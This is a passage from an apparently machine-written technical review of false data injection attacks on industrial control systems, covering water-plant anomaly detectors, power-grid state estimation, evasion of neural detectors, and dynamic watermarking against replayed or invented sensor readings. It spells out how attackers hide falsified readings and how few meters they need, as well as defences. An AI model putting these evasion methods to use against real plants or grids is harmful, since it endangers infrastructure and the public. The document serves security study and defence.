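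which triggers the alarm. If the attacker reduces the four large differences to 0.1 and the others stay the same, the error falls to 0.0029. The disturbance still shows slightly in 78 honest readings, but their contribution is too small to matter.

The choice of these four sensors favoured the attacker. For each physical attack, the researchers first ran the concealment attack without limits, then allowed it to change only the four sensors it had changed most often. The four could therefore differ from one physical attack to the next, and a real intruder would have to control the right ones in advance.

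The researchers also tested a more realistic limit, in which the attacker controls only the sensors of a single PLC. On WADI, the iterative attack again reduced recall to 0.12. The plant's three PLCs handle 103 sensors in total, or about 34 each, so this attacker probably controlled many more than four sensors but could not choose them freely from across the plant. The learned attack reduced recall to 0.36, or to 0.45 if the attacker could read only that PLC's sensors.

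Replaying old readings through a single PLC barely helped the attacker on WADI, where recall was 0.64. On BATADAL it lowered recall to 0.36, almost as much as the other two methods did, although replaying 35 selected sensors had raised recall. The sensors of one substation often measure the same tank or pump, so their old readings probably agree with one another. Selecting sensors from across the plant is more likely to replay only some of the readings that should agree.

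### Speed and live tests

An attacker has to produce each false reading before the next one is due. On WADI, where readings are due every second, the iterative attack took 0.60 seconds on average, but its time varied enough that some readings would have been late. The learned attack took about five milliseconds. The learned attack also worked on two other kinds of neural network trained on BATADAL, lowering their recall from 0.63 to 0.12 and from 0.67 to 0.18 when the attacker could change every sensor's readings.

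The team then installed the detector at the WADI plant and repeated five physical attacks. The detector flagged four of them without concealment and none when they were concealed with either of the two new methods. The attacker could change every sensor in this test, so it shows that the methods are fast enough to use on a running plant but doesn't test an attacker who controls only a single PLC.

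Erba and colleagues argue that adversarial training doesn't apply to this kind of detector, because the defender has no attack examples to turn into adversarial ones. A plant could simulate some attacks, as BATADAL does, but the detector would then depend on how well the simulation covered what a real attacker might do.

### Counting compromised sensors

Zizzo and colleagues also measured the size of an attack by the number of sensors the attacker takes. The attacker can send any values from a sensor they have taken, but cannot spread small changes over many sensors without taking each one. The tests used SWaT, a six-stage plant that treats water rather than distributing it. The detector predicts the next reading of every sensor and raises an alarm if the accumulated prediction error for any one of them is too large, so unaltered readings from other sensors can't dilute a large error.

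Their simplest attack calculates the reading the detector predicts for a compromised sensor and sends that instead of the real one. The prediction error for that sensor disappears, but other sensors may still raise alarms. A stronger attack adjusts the false readings over the whole period so that the detector's predictions for the uncompromised sensors also come closer to their true values. One physical attack, an attempt to drain a tank too far, caused alarms on four sensors. Falsifying the readings of a single level sensor hid the attack, because the detector used those readings to predict the others.

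This is hard to calculate because changing a reading also changes the detector's prediction of the next one, and the attacker's next reading has to match that prediction. Ordinary gradient steps sometimes increased the error, so the attack has to search for a suitable step size each time.

| | Level and flow sensors only | Pumps and valves as well |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and actuators monitored | 12 | 26 |
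| Physical attacks detected, of 34 | 24 | 29 |
| Of these, hidden by the attacker | 23 | 27 |
| Average number compromised | 2.87 | 3.74 |
| Still hidden from a retrained detector | 18 | 15 |

Replay needed 10.26 of the 26 on average. When limited to the 12 level and flow sensors, it hid only two attacks, because the unaltered pump and valve states contradicted the replayed readings.

Zizzo and colleagues required the attacker to avoid triggering any alarm throughout the attack, whereas Erba and colleagues counted the moments without an alarm. Zizzo and colleagues' attacker also had more information, since it knew the detector and could predict how the plant would behave during the attack, apart from random sensor noise. That noise caused the three failures in the table. The last row shows that some of the attacks stopped working against a second detector trained on the same data, so the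 attacker relied partly on knowing the exact detector.

The number of compromised sensors doesn't determine how many break-ins an attack requires. An attacker might need only one break-in to compromise four sensors on the same PLC, but four if the sensors are on separate PLCs. Zizzo and colleagues counted individual sensors rather than PLCs because this shows which sensor is the weakest.

### An attacker who cannot see the other readings

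Most of these attackers could read data from the whole plant. Li, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *ConAML*, consider that unrealistic for a large network. In their strictest test, the attacker could neither read nor change the uncompromised sensors and had no access to the detector. Any changes to the compromised sensors' readings also had to obey the linear physical laws linking those sensors.

The attacker replaces the unknown readings with samples from old data, then searches for one change to the known readings that evades a substitute detector for most of these samples. If the change works across the likely values of the unknown readings, the attacker doesn't need to see them.

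Every change also has to respect the physics. If one meter must equal the sum of two others, the attacker can choose the changes to those two freely and has to calculate the third. For any set of laws that can be written as linear equations with a matrix $\Phi$, the change $\Delta$ must satisfy

$$\Phi \Delta = 0.$$

Inequalities restrict the attack less than equations do, because they have no effect until a step would violate one. The attack then treats that inequality as an equation for the next step.

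Li and colleagues tested the method on the seven flow meters at SWaT, whose layout produces three rules (the first digit of each meter's number gives the stage of the plant):

$$F_{301} \le F_{201}, \qquad |F_{401} - F_{501}| \le \epsilon_1,$$
$$|(F_{502} + F_{503}) - (F_{501} + F_{504})| \le \epsilon_2.$$

The constants $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ allow for measurement noise. When the attacker compromised two, five or seven flow meters, the detector recognised only 1.3%, 2.3% and 1.1% of the abnormal readings, respectively. Before the attack, it classified 97.2% of all readings correctly.

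The rules did limit how far the attacker could falsify the readings. With all seven meters compromised, an attacker who knew the detector and ignored the rules moved the readings about ten times as far as one who obeyed them. The limit matters if the attacker wants staff to believe in a large false flow.

An attacker who could read every sensor, but had to practise on a substitute detector, did much worse with seven meters. The real detector recognised 89.3% of the altered readings. This attack stops as soon as it fools the substitute, so it may leave the readings too close to the decision boundary to fool a different model. The attack with unknown readings has to work for many samples at once, which probably pushes the readings further past the boundary.

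The result is less alarming for a real plant for two reasons. First, Li and colleagues created the abnormal readings by adding random noise to normal ones, so the attack disguised noise rather than a stopped pump. Second, their formal model includes only laws that relate compromised sensors to each other. In the tank example, the rule that exposes the attacker links the compromised level sensor to uncompromised flow meters. An attacker who can't read those meters doesn't know what level would satisfy the rule.

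Li and colleagues also criticise the learned attack of Erba and colleagues, because a neural network that imitates normal data may not satisfy physical laws exactly. When they applied the attack to power-grid data, over 90% of the examples it generated broke those laws. The detector that Erba and colleagues attacked had no physical laws built in, so an operator could strengthen it by adding a separate check of the known equations.

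### Laws learned from the readings

A plant may have too many laws to write down by hand. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2025) learns linear ones from normal data. If an inflow $x_1$ always equals the sum of two outflows $x_2$ and $x_3$, then multiplying the three readings by 1, −1 and −1 and adding the results always gives zero. The method searches for multipliers with this property, and the attack must keep each sum close to its usual value.

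A single change designed to work when added to many different readings succeeded on 49.6% of test readings from SWaT and 12.2% from WADI, compared with 10.7% and 1.1% for ConAML. Calculating a separate change for each reading raised the success rate to 91.2% on SWaT and 25.6% on WADI.

These results provide little evidence about whether an attacker could hide a physical attack through one substation. The attacker knew the detector and could change any sensor, and the single change was designed to make normal readings look abnormal, which would help someone who wants to exhaust staff with false alarms. The learned rule was also the only physical restriction on the SWaT and WADI attacks, and a real operator could check many more.

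### Why plants don't authenticate every reading

A message authentication code on each reading would stop an attacker on the network from changing it unnoticed. Erba and colleagues accept that fully authenticated sensor signals would eventually prevent concealment within the plant, but note that this would add costs to normal operation. Many field devices are decades old and support neither authentication nor encryption, and any new security feature has to work alongside them.

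Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues add that old devices often lack the capacity to re-authenticate frequently. Short delays that an office network would tolerate can cause a plant's controller to lose commands. An operator might have to replace many working devices or add hardware that computes the tags for them.

How much protection this buys depends on which device computes the tag.

| Tag computed by | Changes on the network | False readings from a compromised PLC | False readings from a compromised sensor |
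|---|---|---|---|
| The PLC | Detected | Not detected | Not detected |
| The sensor | Detected | Detected | Not detected |

Adding tags at the PLC is probably cheaper, since there are far fewer PLCs than sensors. But an attacker who has taken over the PLC can attach a valid tag to any value, which is the situation Erba and colleagues tested with a single substation. If the sensors added the tags instead, that attacker could still withhold readings but not alter them. Neither arrangement helps if the attacker breaks into the computer that runs the detector and changes the readings after it has checked the tags.

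Even tags from the sensors don't help against an attacker who can reach a sensor, and Li and colleagues point out that many sensors are in places that are hard to guard. The attacker might extract the key, or let water into the chamber around a level gauge without touching the electronics. The operator would then have to rely on other sensors to detect the false value. Erba and colleagues also assume that the supervisory system only receives data. A system that adds a secret signal to its commands has another way to detect old readings that an attacker replays.

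BALLAST keeps changing the network addresses of the plant's devices, so an intruder's map of the network soon becomes outdated. It doesn't require the field devices to compute tags. Careless address changes could interrupt control of the plant, so a learned model first predicts the physical effect of each change and blocks any that might push water levels or acidity outside safe limits. In tests based on SWaT, BALLAST cut the success rate of the attacker's network scans by 85%. The plant stayed within its limits in all 50 runs, whereas it exceeded them five times under the closest earlier design.

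Changing addresses makes a PLC harder to find, but it doesn't correct the readings of one that the attacker already controls. Authentication at the sensor does address that problem, and an operator might begin with only some of the sensors. The WADI results suggest that this could achieve little if the operator chose the wrong ones. Authenticating 78 of the 82 sensors would still leave four unprotected, and in the attacker's best case four were enough to reduce recall to 0.12. Engineers have also studied how to choose which electricity meters to protect.

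## Electricity grids: how many meters must be protected

The control centre of an electricity grid receives readings from hundreds or thousands of meters, many over unencrypted links. Protecting every meter at once would cost too much, so the operator has to choose which ones to protect. In the water plant, only experiments could show which sensors mattered to a learned detector. But the standard alarm in a grid uses a linear equation, which gives an exact condition for the set of meters to protect.

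### How the control centre estimates the state

A grid is a network of power lines that meet at junctions called buses, where generators and consumers also connect. Power flows along a line when the alternating voltages at its two ends are slightly out of step. The phase angle at each bus describes the timing of its voltage. Meters mostly record power flows, and software estimates the phase angles from these readings, a process called state estimation. Staff use the estimates to judge, for example, whether the grid would keep working if it lost a line.

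Many studies use a simplified version called the DC model. As Sayghe, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks*, explain, it ignores the resistance of the lines, fixes the size of every voltage and assumes small differences between neighbouring angles. Each reading is then a weighted sum of angles plus noise:

$$z = Hx + e.$$

Here $z$ holds the $m$ readings, $x$ the $n$ unknown angles and $e$ the measurement errors. The matrix $H$ depends on which lines are connected and on their electrical properties. One bus is the reference and has an angle of zero, so a grid with $n+1$ buses has $n$ unknown angles.

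There are usually more readings than angles, and because of noise no set of angles fits them all exactly. The software picks the angles with the smallest weighted sum of squared errors,

$$\hat{x} = (H^T W H)^{-1} H^T W z,$$

where the diagonal matrix $W$ gives precise meters more weight. It then computes the residual, $z - H\hat{x}$, and raises an alarm if its length exceeds a threshold $\tau$. A broken meter usually contradicts the meters around it, which makes the residual large.

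### False readings that fit the grid

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, describe how to get past this alarm, an attack they first published in 2009. The attacker adds a vector $a$ to the readings and chooses it so that $a = Hc$ for some nonzero $c$. The estimate becomes

$$\hat{x}_{\text{bad}} = \hat{x} + (H^T W H)^{-1} H^T W H c = \hat{x} + c,$$

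and the new residual is

$$(z + Hc) - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x}.$$

The attack leaves the residual unchanged but makes the estimated angles wrong by $c$, which can be as large as the attacker likes. The alarm cannot detect the attack because the false readings are consistent with another state the grid could be in.

Take a grid with three buses. The third is the reference, and the other two have unknown angles $x_1$ and $x_2$. In convenient units, meter 1 reads $x_1 - x_2$, meter 2 reads $x_1$ and meter 3 reads $x_2$, so

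$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose the true angles are 5 and 3, there is no noise and all meters have equal weight.

| Readings | Meter 1 | Meter 2 | Meter 3 | Estimated angles | Length of residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 2 | 5 | 3 | 5 and 3 | 0 |
| Meter 3 raised by 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 5.33 and 3.67 | 0.58 |
| Meter 3 raised by 1, meter 1 lowered by 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 and 4 | 0 |

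If an attacker changes only meter 3, the readings contradict each other. If the attacker also changes meter 1 to match, the contradiction disappears and the control centre accepts an angle of 4 instead of 3. This attack is $a = (-1, 0, 1)$, which equals $Hc$ for $c = (0, 1)$.

### The condition for protection

Suppose the operator makes some of the meters impossible to falsify, and let $H_P$ be the rows of $H$ that belong to them. A hidden attack must leave those readings alone, so it has to satisfy

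$$H_P\, c = 0.$$

If $H_P$ has full column rank, meaning that the protected readings determine all $n$ angles, the only solution to $H_P c = 0$ is $c = 0$, and no hidden attack exists. If the rank is lower, some nonzero $c$ solves the equation, and the attack $a = Hc$ changes at least one unprotected reading because $H$ has full column rank. Bobba, Rogers and colleagues (2010) showed in *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* that full column rank of $H_P$ is necessary and sufficient to rule out hidden attacks.

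In the three-bus grid, protecting meter 2 forces $c_1 = 0$ but leaves $c_2$ free, so the attack $(-1, 0, 1)$ still works. Protecting meters 2 and 3 forces both $c_1$ and $c_2$ to zero, so no attack works, even though anyone can still write to meter 1.

The operator needs at least $n$ protected meters, but not every set of $n$ is enough. Suppose the grid had a fourth meter that also read $x_1$. Protecting meters 2 and 4 would secure $x_1$ twice and leave $x_2$ unprotected, so the attacker could still falsify meters 1 and 3.

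Bobba and colleagues also consider verifying some of the angles independently. A trusted measurement of $x_2$ adds the row $(0, 1)$ to $H_P$, just as protecting meter 3 would. Phasor measurement units, which time their measurements by GPS, can supply such readings.

The same equation shows how many meters an attacker needs. An attacker who controls $k$ meters cannot alter the other $m - k$, and these restrict the attack just as protected meters do. If $m - k$ is smaller than $n$, the unaltered readings cannot determine all the angles. An attacker who controls any $m - n + 1$ or more meters can therefore always build a hidden attack, as Liu, Ning and Reiter prove. In the three-bus grid, any two meters are enough.

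An attacker who chooses the meters well can need far fewer than that. On a standard test grid with 300 buses and 1,122 meters, the theorem applies only to an attacker who controls more than 800 meters, but in simulations Liu, Ning and Reiter usually needed 10 to put a chosen error into one angle. The number is small because an angle affects only the meters at its own bus, on the lines that meet there and at the neighbouring buses, so most entries in its column of $H$ are zero. When the attacker didn't care which angles were wrong, a simple search found an attack on four meters in about 110 milliseconds.

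### Choosing meters on a limited budget

An operator who can't yet afford $n$ protected meters must decide which to protect first. *Stealth Attacks and Protection Schemes for State Estimators in Power Systems* (Dán and Sandberg, 2010) computes the smallest number of meters an attacker would have to falsify to change each reading without raising the residual. It then proposes two greedy methods, which protect one meter at a time and recompute the attacks after each choice.

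- MSM (most shortest minimal attacks) looks only at the cheapest attacks in the whole grid and protects the meter that appears in most of them.
- MMA (most minimal attacks) looks at the cheapest attacks on every reading and protects the meter that appears in most of those.

The three-bus grid has three smallest attacks, on meters 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. Each meter appears in two of them, so the methods can start with any meter. If they start with meter 2, only the attack on meters 1 and 3 remains, and protecting either of those meters blocks it.

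Dán and Sandberg tested both methods on a grid with 14 buses, 13 unknown angles and 54 meters. Before any protection, the smallest attack changed four meters, and an attacker could falsify most readings by changing six others as well. MSM was faster at raising the minimum number of meters an attacker had to change. MMA left that minimum unchanged for the first eight protected meters, but it did more to raise the average number needed to falsify a reading. Both methods reached full protection with 13 meters, so an operator who upgrades this grid gradually protects no more meters than necessary.

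At each substation, a remote terminal unit collects all the readings and sends them on. As with a PLC in the water plant, an intruder who takes over the unit can change any of these readings, so an operator can protect them all by securing the unit.

| Test grid | Units in total | Units for full protection, MSM | Units for full protection, MMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 14 | 4 | 4 |
| 118 buses | 118 | 34 | 37 |

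The different totals for the larger grid show that a greedy method doesn't always find the smallest set. Every unit must at least be protected or have a protected neighbour, since otherwise an attacker can shift the angle at that bus alone. On the 14-bus grid, protecting units 2, 8, 10 and 13 meets this requirement, but an attacker can still hide false data by taking over units 4, 7 and 9.

Partial protection helped little on the 118-bus grid. Even when protection was nearly complete, an attacker needed to compromise only a few units, so Dán and Sandberg favour protecting the full set if all readings are equally important.

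### What the guarantee assumes

The proof uses the linear DC model, but real power flows are nonlinear. Liu, Ning and Reiter note that this model becomes inaccurate for large grids, which may also limit the damage an attack based on it can do. With nonlinear flows, full column rank near the current operating point still rules out small hidden changes of state, but not a very different state that happens to produce the same protected readings.

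The operator also needs the correct $H$. If the operator believes a disconnected line is in service, the equations describe the wrong grid. An attacker who can falsify a switch's status as well as the meter readings can cause this error, and the condition on $H_P$ doesn't cover such an attack.

A protected meter must really be secure. If an attacker extracts the key from meter 3 in the three-bus grid, the attack $(-1, 0, 1)$ becomes possible again, and the operator has no reason to suspect it.

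Even when all three assumptions hold, an attack is certain to change the residual but may not trigger the alarm. Suppose meters 2 and 3 are protected and the alarm threshold is 0.3. Without noise, an attacker can add 0.5 to meter 1, which moves each estimated angle by 0.17 and gives a residual of 0.29. Liu, Ning and Reiter use the term "generalised false data injection" for attacks that exploit this tolerance. A detector can reduce the tolerance by using the locations of secured sensors. *Detection of False Data Injection Attacks in Power Systems* (2023) reports that, in simulations, this increased the probability of detection by up to 30% over earlier detectors of the same type, at the same rate of false alarms.

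The attacker needs to know the grid's layout, which changes with maintenance and faults. Normally only the control centre knows it, but later researchers weakened this requirement by estimating the structure of $H$ from recorded readings. Experienced staff may also notice an implausible state, even if it satisfies the equations.

### Neural detectors and how attackers evade them

A false state can be physically possible but unusual for the time of day or the weather, and a learned detector can look for such anomalies without any new hardware. For example, *Dynamic Detection of False Data Injection Attack in Smart Grid* (Niu, Li and Sun, 2018) trained a neural network to predict the next readings from earlier ones and from network traffic. The detector raises an alarm when the actual readings differ too much from the prediction.

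Such detectors are open to evasion attacks. *Towards Adversarial-Resilient Deep Neural Networks for False Data Injection Attack Detection* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes a network trained on simulated readings from the 118-bus grid, half of them containing false data. The network recognised 98.6% of ordinary false data. It was then tested against an attacker who had full knowledge of the network and of $H$, and who controlled 75 to 90 of the 186 meters.

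The attacker starts with hidden false data $a = Hc$ and adds a further change $v$ to fool the network. At each step, the attack computes which way to move the compromised readings and projects that direction so that $v$ also has the form $Hc'$ for some $c'$. The total change is then $H(c + c')$, which leaves the residual the same. ConAML used this kind of projection on the flow meters of a water plant.

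The table shows recall in per cent. Each range covers three step sizes for the attack.

| Meters compromised | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.9–3.9 | 5.9–15.0 |
| 80 | 10.9–18.9 | 43.1–47.2 |
| 85 | 3.9–7.0 | 61.0–63.9 |
| 90 | 3.9–12.9 | 62.2–69.3 |

Adversarial training helped, but it took 650 seconds instead of 10 and still missed at least three attacks in ten. With it, recall rose with the number of compromised meters, although controlling more meters should normally help the attacker. Each row used a different random set of meters, which may explain the rise, or the search may have missed stronger attacks.

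Li and colleagues also tried defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the probabilities the first one produces and makes it less sensitive to small changes. Recall stayed below 60% at every setting and was often below 20%. The method was designed to resist small changes to images, but an attacker on a grid can make larger changes as long as they satisfy the equations.

Their own defence inserts zeros before and after the readings, in proportions chosen at random each time, so the attacker doesn't know which input of the network will receive which reading. Four zeros give five possible positions, so an attack that works in only one should fail four times in five. The defence raised recall considerably and lowered accuracy on ordinary data from 98.9% to about 96%. But some attacks worked in several positions, and the researchers accept that an attacker could design for this,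 though they didn't test that case.

Some newer detectors also locate the attack by identifying which angles it has falsified. *LESSON* (Tian, Shen and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack that fooled these detectors as well. It searches over $c$ instead of the readings, so every candidate has the form $Hc$. The attack always succeeded on the 118-bus grid, and it succeeded more than 60% of the time in the hardest case on the 14-bus and 30-bus grids.

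These adversarial attacks must still satisfy $a = Hc$ to avoid triggering the residual alarm. Under the linear model, protecting a set of meters whose rows of $H$ have full column rank therefore prevents them too, however easily they evade the neural network. Learned detectors are most useful to an operator who has not yet protected such a set.

### Readings with too little noise

An attacker who doesn't know $H$ can train a neural network on old readings to generate new ones. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (Liu, Wu and Liu, 2026) shows that such readings fit the grid's equations more closely than real readings do. A generator trained to minimise squared error learns to produce the average of the readings it has seen. If a line carries a flow of 5 and its meter reads 4.9, 5.1, 4.95 and 5.05, the generator will tend to produce 5.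 It reproduces the part of the reading that depends on the state of the grid but loses much of the random error.

The usual alarm adds up the squared residuals, each divided by the variance of its meter's noise, and goes off only when this sum, $J$, is too large. With genuine noise, $J$ averages about $m - n$. Liu, Wu and Liu propose a two-sided test, which also raises an alarm when $J$ falls below the 2.5th percentile of its normal values. The test needs no examples of attacks.

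The experiments used the full nonlinear model on two grids. The 14-bus grid had 68 readings and 27 unknowns, and the median $J$ for genuine readings was 40.2. The 118-bus grid had 591 readings and 235 unknowns, and the median was 354.7.

| Grid | How the attacker generates readings | Median $J$ | Detected by usual alarm (%) | Detected by two-sided test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | Predicts all readings from a few | 7.7 | 3 | 93 |
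| 14 buses | Autoencoder | 10.0 | 1 | 89 |
| 14 buses | Autoencoder with a generative adversarial network | 1.9 | 5 | 92 |
| 118 buses | Predicts all readings from a few | 16.0 | 4 | 99 |
| 118 buses | Autoencoder | 12.4 | 5 | 99 |
| 118 buses | Autoencoder with a generative adversarial network | 8.0 | 2 | 99 |

Both tests raised false alarms on 4% to 5% of genuine readings, so the usual alarm did no better than chance on the generated readings. Classifiers trained on the older kind of false data detected that kind with F1 scores of at least 0.96, but scored between 0 and 0.69 on the generated readings.

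An attacker might stop training the generator early, while its errors are still large enough to make up for the missing noise. This didn't work on the 14-bus grid because $J$ varied widely between sets of readings. Whenever the usual alarm caught 6% or less, the two-sided test caught at least 73%.

The results depend on the kind of noise. The main tests used Gaussian noise that was independent across meters. With heavy-tailed, uniform or correlated noise, detection of the autoencoder attack on the 14-bus grid fell to between 70% and 88%. A classifier trained on 100 genuine and 100 generated readings, all labelled, raised detection back to about 99%, but it also raised false alarms on 6% to 10% of genuine readings.

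The two-sided test doesn't help against the original attack, because adding $Hc$ to genuine readings keeps their noise and, under the linear model, leaves $J$ unchanged. Liu, Wu and Liu also leave adaptive attackers to future work. An attacker who generates readings could respond to the test by adding random noise, and old records may show roughly how much each meter needs. This would be harder if the commands sent to power generators carried a secret random signal, because the generated readings would also have to reflect that signal.

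## Control systems with a secret random signal added to the commands

*Dynamic Watermarking* (Satchidanandan and Kumar, 2016) describes how the Stuxnet malware attacked an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. The malware took over the computers that controlled the plant's centrifuges and ran the centrifuges at speeds that tore them apart. Before each attack, it recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings, which it played back in a loop during the attack so that the alarm software and the control room staff received readings that looked normal.

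An attacker who replays old readings from only some of a water network's sensors is often detected, because those readings conflict with the true ones. If the attacker replays every sensor, there are no true readings to compare against. If the attacker loops a 21-second recording, a detector could look for exact repeats, since real measurement noise doesn't repeat. An attacker who records a whole day of readings avoids that check.

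Adding a secret random signal to its commands lets a controller recognise old sensor readings. Suppose the controller wants a pump to move 1.80 cubic metres an hour. The random signal makes the pump move 1.83 now and 1.78 a minute later, and an accurate flow meter shows these small changes. If an attacker replays yesterday's readings instead, the controller can compare them with its record of today's signal and see that they don't match.

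### Why an ordinary detector misses a replay

Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli introduced this defence, now known as physical watermarking, in *Secure Control against Replay Attacks* (2009). Many control systems have a detector that predicts each reading from a model of the plant and the latest commands, and raises an alarm when the prediction errors are too large. But during a replay attack, the controller works from the recorded readings too, so it issues roughly the same commands as when they were recorded, and the predictions match the readings. Chen, Cecilia and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* that, under some stability conditions, such a detector eventually reports a replay no more often than it raises false alarms.

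Mo and Sinopoli found that a control system with a linear plant is vulnerable to replay only if the matrix $(A+BL)(I-KC)$ is stable, meaning that its repeated powers shrink to zero. Here $A$, $B$ and $C$ describe the plant, $L$ is the controller's feedback gain, and $K$ is the gain with which software corrects its estimate of the plant's state after each reading. When the matrix is stable, any mismatch between the software's estimate and the recording soon dies out.

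Satchidanandan and Kumar call their version dynamic watermarking. It covers sensors that may report anything at all, including readings that an attacker has invented.

### Two tests on the reported readings

Their simplest plant has a single state $x$, such as a temperature, which changes according to

$$x[t+1] = a\,x[t] + b\,u[t] + w[t+1].$$

Here $u$ is the command and $w$ is random noise with variance $\sigma_w^2$. The number $a$ gives the share of the state that carries over to the next step, and $b$ gives the effect of a command. The sensor measures $x$ but reports $z$, which may be different. The actuator applies

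$$u[t] = g_t(z^t) + e[t],$$

where $g_t$ is the ordinary control rule, applied to all the reports so far, and $e$ is the private excitation. The actuator draws $e$ afresh at each step from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\sigma_e^2$. Anyone may know the distribution, but only the actuator knows the values.

If the sensor is honest, the actuator can subtract the effects of the previous state and of its own command from each report, and only the noise $w$ remains. If it leaves the excitation in, the remainder is $be + w$. The actuator checks the average square of both remainders. As the number of readings $T$ grows, honest reports satisfy

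$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\bigl(z[k+1]-az[k]-bg_k(z^k)-be[k]\bigr)^2 \to \sigma_w^2,$$

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\bigl(z[k+1]-az[k]-bg_k(z^k)\bigr)^2 \to b^2\sigma_e^2+\sigma_w^2.$$

Suppose the noise has variance 1, $b = 1$, the excitation has variance 0.25, and the control rule uses only the latest report. During a replay, the commands match those from the day of the recording except for the excitation. The first remainder is therefore the old noise plus the old excitation minus the new excitation, with variance 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5.

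| What the sensor reports | First test (should give 1.00) | Second test (should give 1.25) |
|---|---|---|
| True readings | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| An old recording | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| Simulated readings with noise of variance 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Simulated readings from an attacker who knows $e$ | 1.00 | 1.25 |

Without excitation, the first test would give 1.00 for both the true readings and the recording, so it could not detect the replay.

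The third row shows why the actuator needs a second test. A malicious sensor with access to the plant model can report simulated readings with its own noise added. If that noise has a variance of 0.75, the excitation missing from the simulation contributes the other 0.25, so the first test gives the expected value, but the second test does not. Readings that a neural network generates for an electricity grid would have the same weakness, even if the attacker added the right amount of noise.

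### Why a lying sensor cannot pass both tests

Satchidanandan and Kumar measure a lie by the distortion $v$ that it adds to the noise. If $r[t]$ is the remainder that the first test squares, the distortion is

$$v[t] = r[t] - w[t],$$

which is always zero for an honest sensor. According to their theorem, reports that pass both tests must satisfy, as $T$ grows,

$$\frac{v[1]^2 + v[2]^2 + \dots + v[T]^2}{T} \to 0.$$

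The average square is the distortion's power, so an undetected sensor can add only distortion with zero average power. The proof has four steps.

1. The first remainder is $v + w$. Its average square can equal $\sigma_w^2$ only if the average of $v^2 + 2vw$ is zero, so any lasting distortion has to cancel part of the real noise.
2. Combined with the first test, the second requires the distortion to be uncorrelated with the excitation.
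3. The sensor sees only the sum $be + w$ and can't separate the two parts. Its best estimate of the noise is a fixed share of that sum, $\sigma_w^2/(b^2\sigma_e^2+\sigma_w^2)$, or 0.8 in the example. A distortion that tracks the noise therefore also tracks the excitation, which the second step rules out.
4. The average of $vw$ must then be zero, and so must the average of $v^2$.

Without the secret signal, the share in the third step would be 1, so the sensor could determine the noise exactly and replace it with any other noise of the same variance.

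The secret signal works like a fragile watermark, such as some that owners put in a model's weights, because changing the readings damages the mark.

The theorem assumes a linear plant with normally distributed noise, where $a$, $b$ and the noise variance are constant and known. It also assumes that the attacker does not control the actuator and that messages cross the network unaltered. Authentication codes can protect the messages, so the excitation is needed only to detect false readings from the sensor itself.

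If the noise is normally distributed, the operator can make the excitation as weak as they like, but weaker excitation slows detection. For other distributions, Satchidanandan and Kumar prove the result only when the excitation's effect on the plant has the same distribution as the noise. Matching the noise in this way doubles the variance of the total disturbance, which raises its standard deviation by 41%.

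### What the excitation costs

The plant has to absorb the random signal all the time, including when nobody is attacking. If the control rule multiplies the latest report by a constant $f$, the average square of the state becomes

$$\frac{\sigma_w^2+b^2\sigma_e^2}{1-|a+bf|^2}.$$

With $a = 0.7$ and $f = -0.2$, the closed-loop gain $a + bf$ is 0.5. The excitation in the example then raises the output variance by 25%, from 1.33 to 1.67. The percentage is the same for any gain, because the excitation affects only the numerator. The standard deviation, which measures the typical deviation from the target, rises by 12%.

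The tests also need time, because a real detector can average only a finite number of readings, and it is more accurate with more of them. Over a window of 100 readings, the first test's average varies by about 0.14 around 1.0 for an honest sensor and by about 0.21 around 1.5 for a replay. An alarm threshold of 1.24 would give a false alarm in 5% of honest windows and catch 89% of replayed ones. At one reading a second, there would be a false alarm about every half hour. Reducing false alarms to 1% of honest windows lowers detection to 74%, but windows of 200 readings raise it to 96% at the same false alarm rate.

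Stronger excitation shortens the wait and costs more. The last column gives the number of readings needed for the same 5% and 89%.

| Excitation variance | Rise in output variance | Readings needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0625 | 6.25% | about 1,200 |
| 0.25 | 25% | about 100 |
| 1 | 100% | about 14 |

Satchidanandan and Kumar used the strongest of these settings in their own simulation, with excitation as large as the noise. The sensor reported its true measurements for 4,500 steps, then began replacing its best estimate of the noise with noise it generated itself. The test statistic stayed within its usual limits until the replacement began and then rose steadily.

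That sensor sent false readings continuously. If a sensor sent them only in short bursts, a long average could hide them, so they suggest testing a moving window of recent readings instead. The detector also can't permanently establish that a sensor is honest, because a "sleeper agent" may report accurately for a long time before it attacks. Some designs reduce the loss in control performance by adding the random signal only part of the time. Chen and colleagues list versions that follow a periodic schedule, limit the average number of watermarked steps, or use the latest prediction error to decide whether to watermark each step.

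### Lies that leave almost no trace

A distortion with zero average power can still do harm, depending on $a$. The error in the reports, $d = z - x$, follows

$$d[t+1] = a\,d[t] + v[t+1].$$

If $a$ lies between −1 and 1, an error fades unless the sensor keeps renewing it. Satchidanandan and Kumar prove that in this case the average square of $d$ is also zero, so the plant performs as well as reported. For example, a sensor that overstates a temperature by 2 when $a = 0.7$ must add 0.6 at every step to maintain the error, which raises the result of the first test from 1.00 to 1.36.

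If $a = 1$, an error persists by itself. For the position of a machine tool, $a$ is roughly 1, because the tool stays where the motor leaves it. A sensor could add 0.01 at each of 100 steps and then stop, and the reported position would be wrong by 1 from then on. The additions would be far too small to notice against noise with variance 1.

The error grows if $a$ is greater than 1. With $a = 1.1$, a single false addition of 0.001 becomes an error of about 14 after 100 steps. The controller keeps the reported state steady while the real state diverges. The theorem still holds, since the sensor distorted only one step, but it does not protect the operator.

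### Keeping the excitation secret

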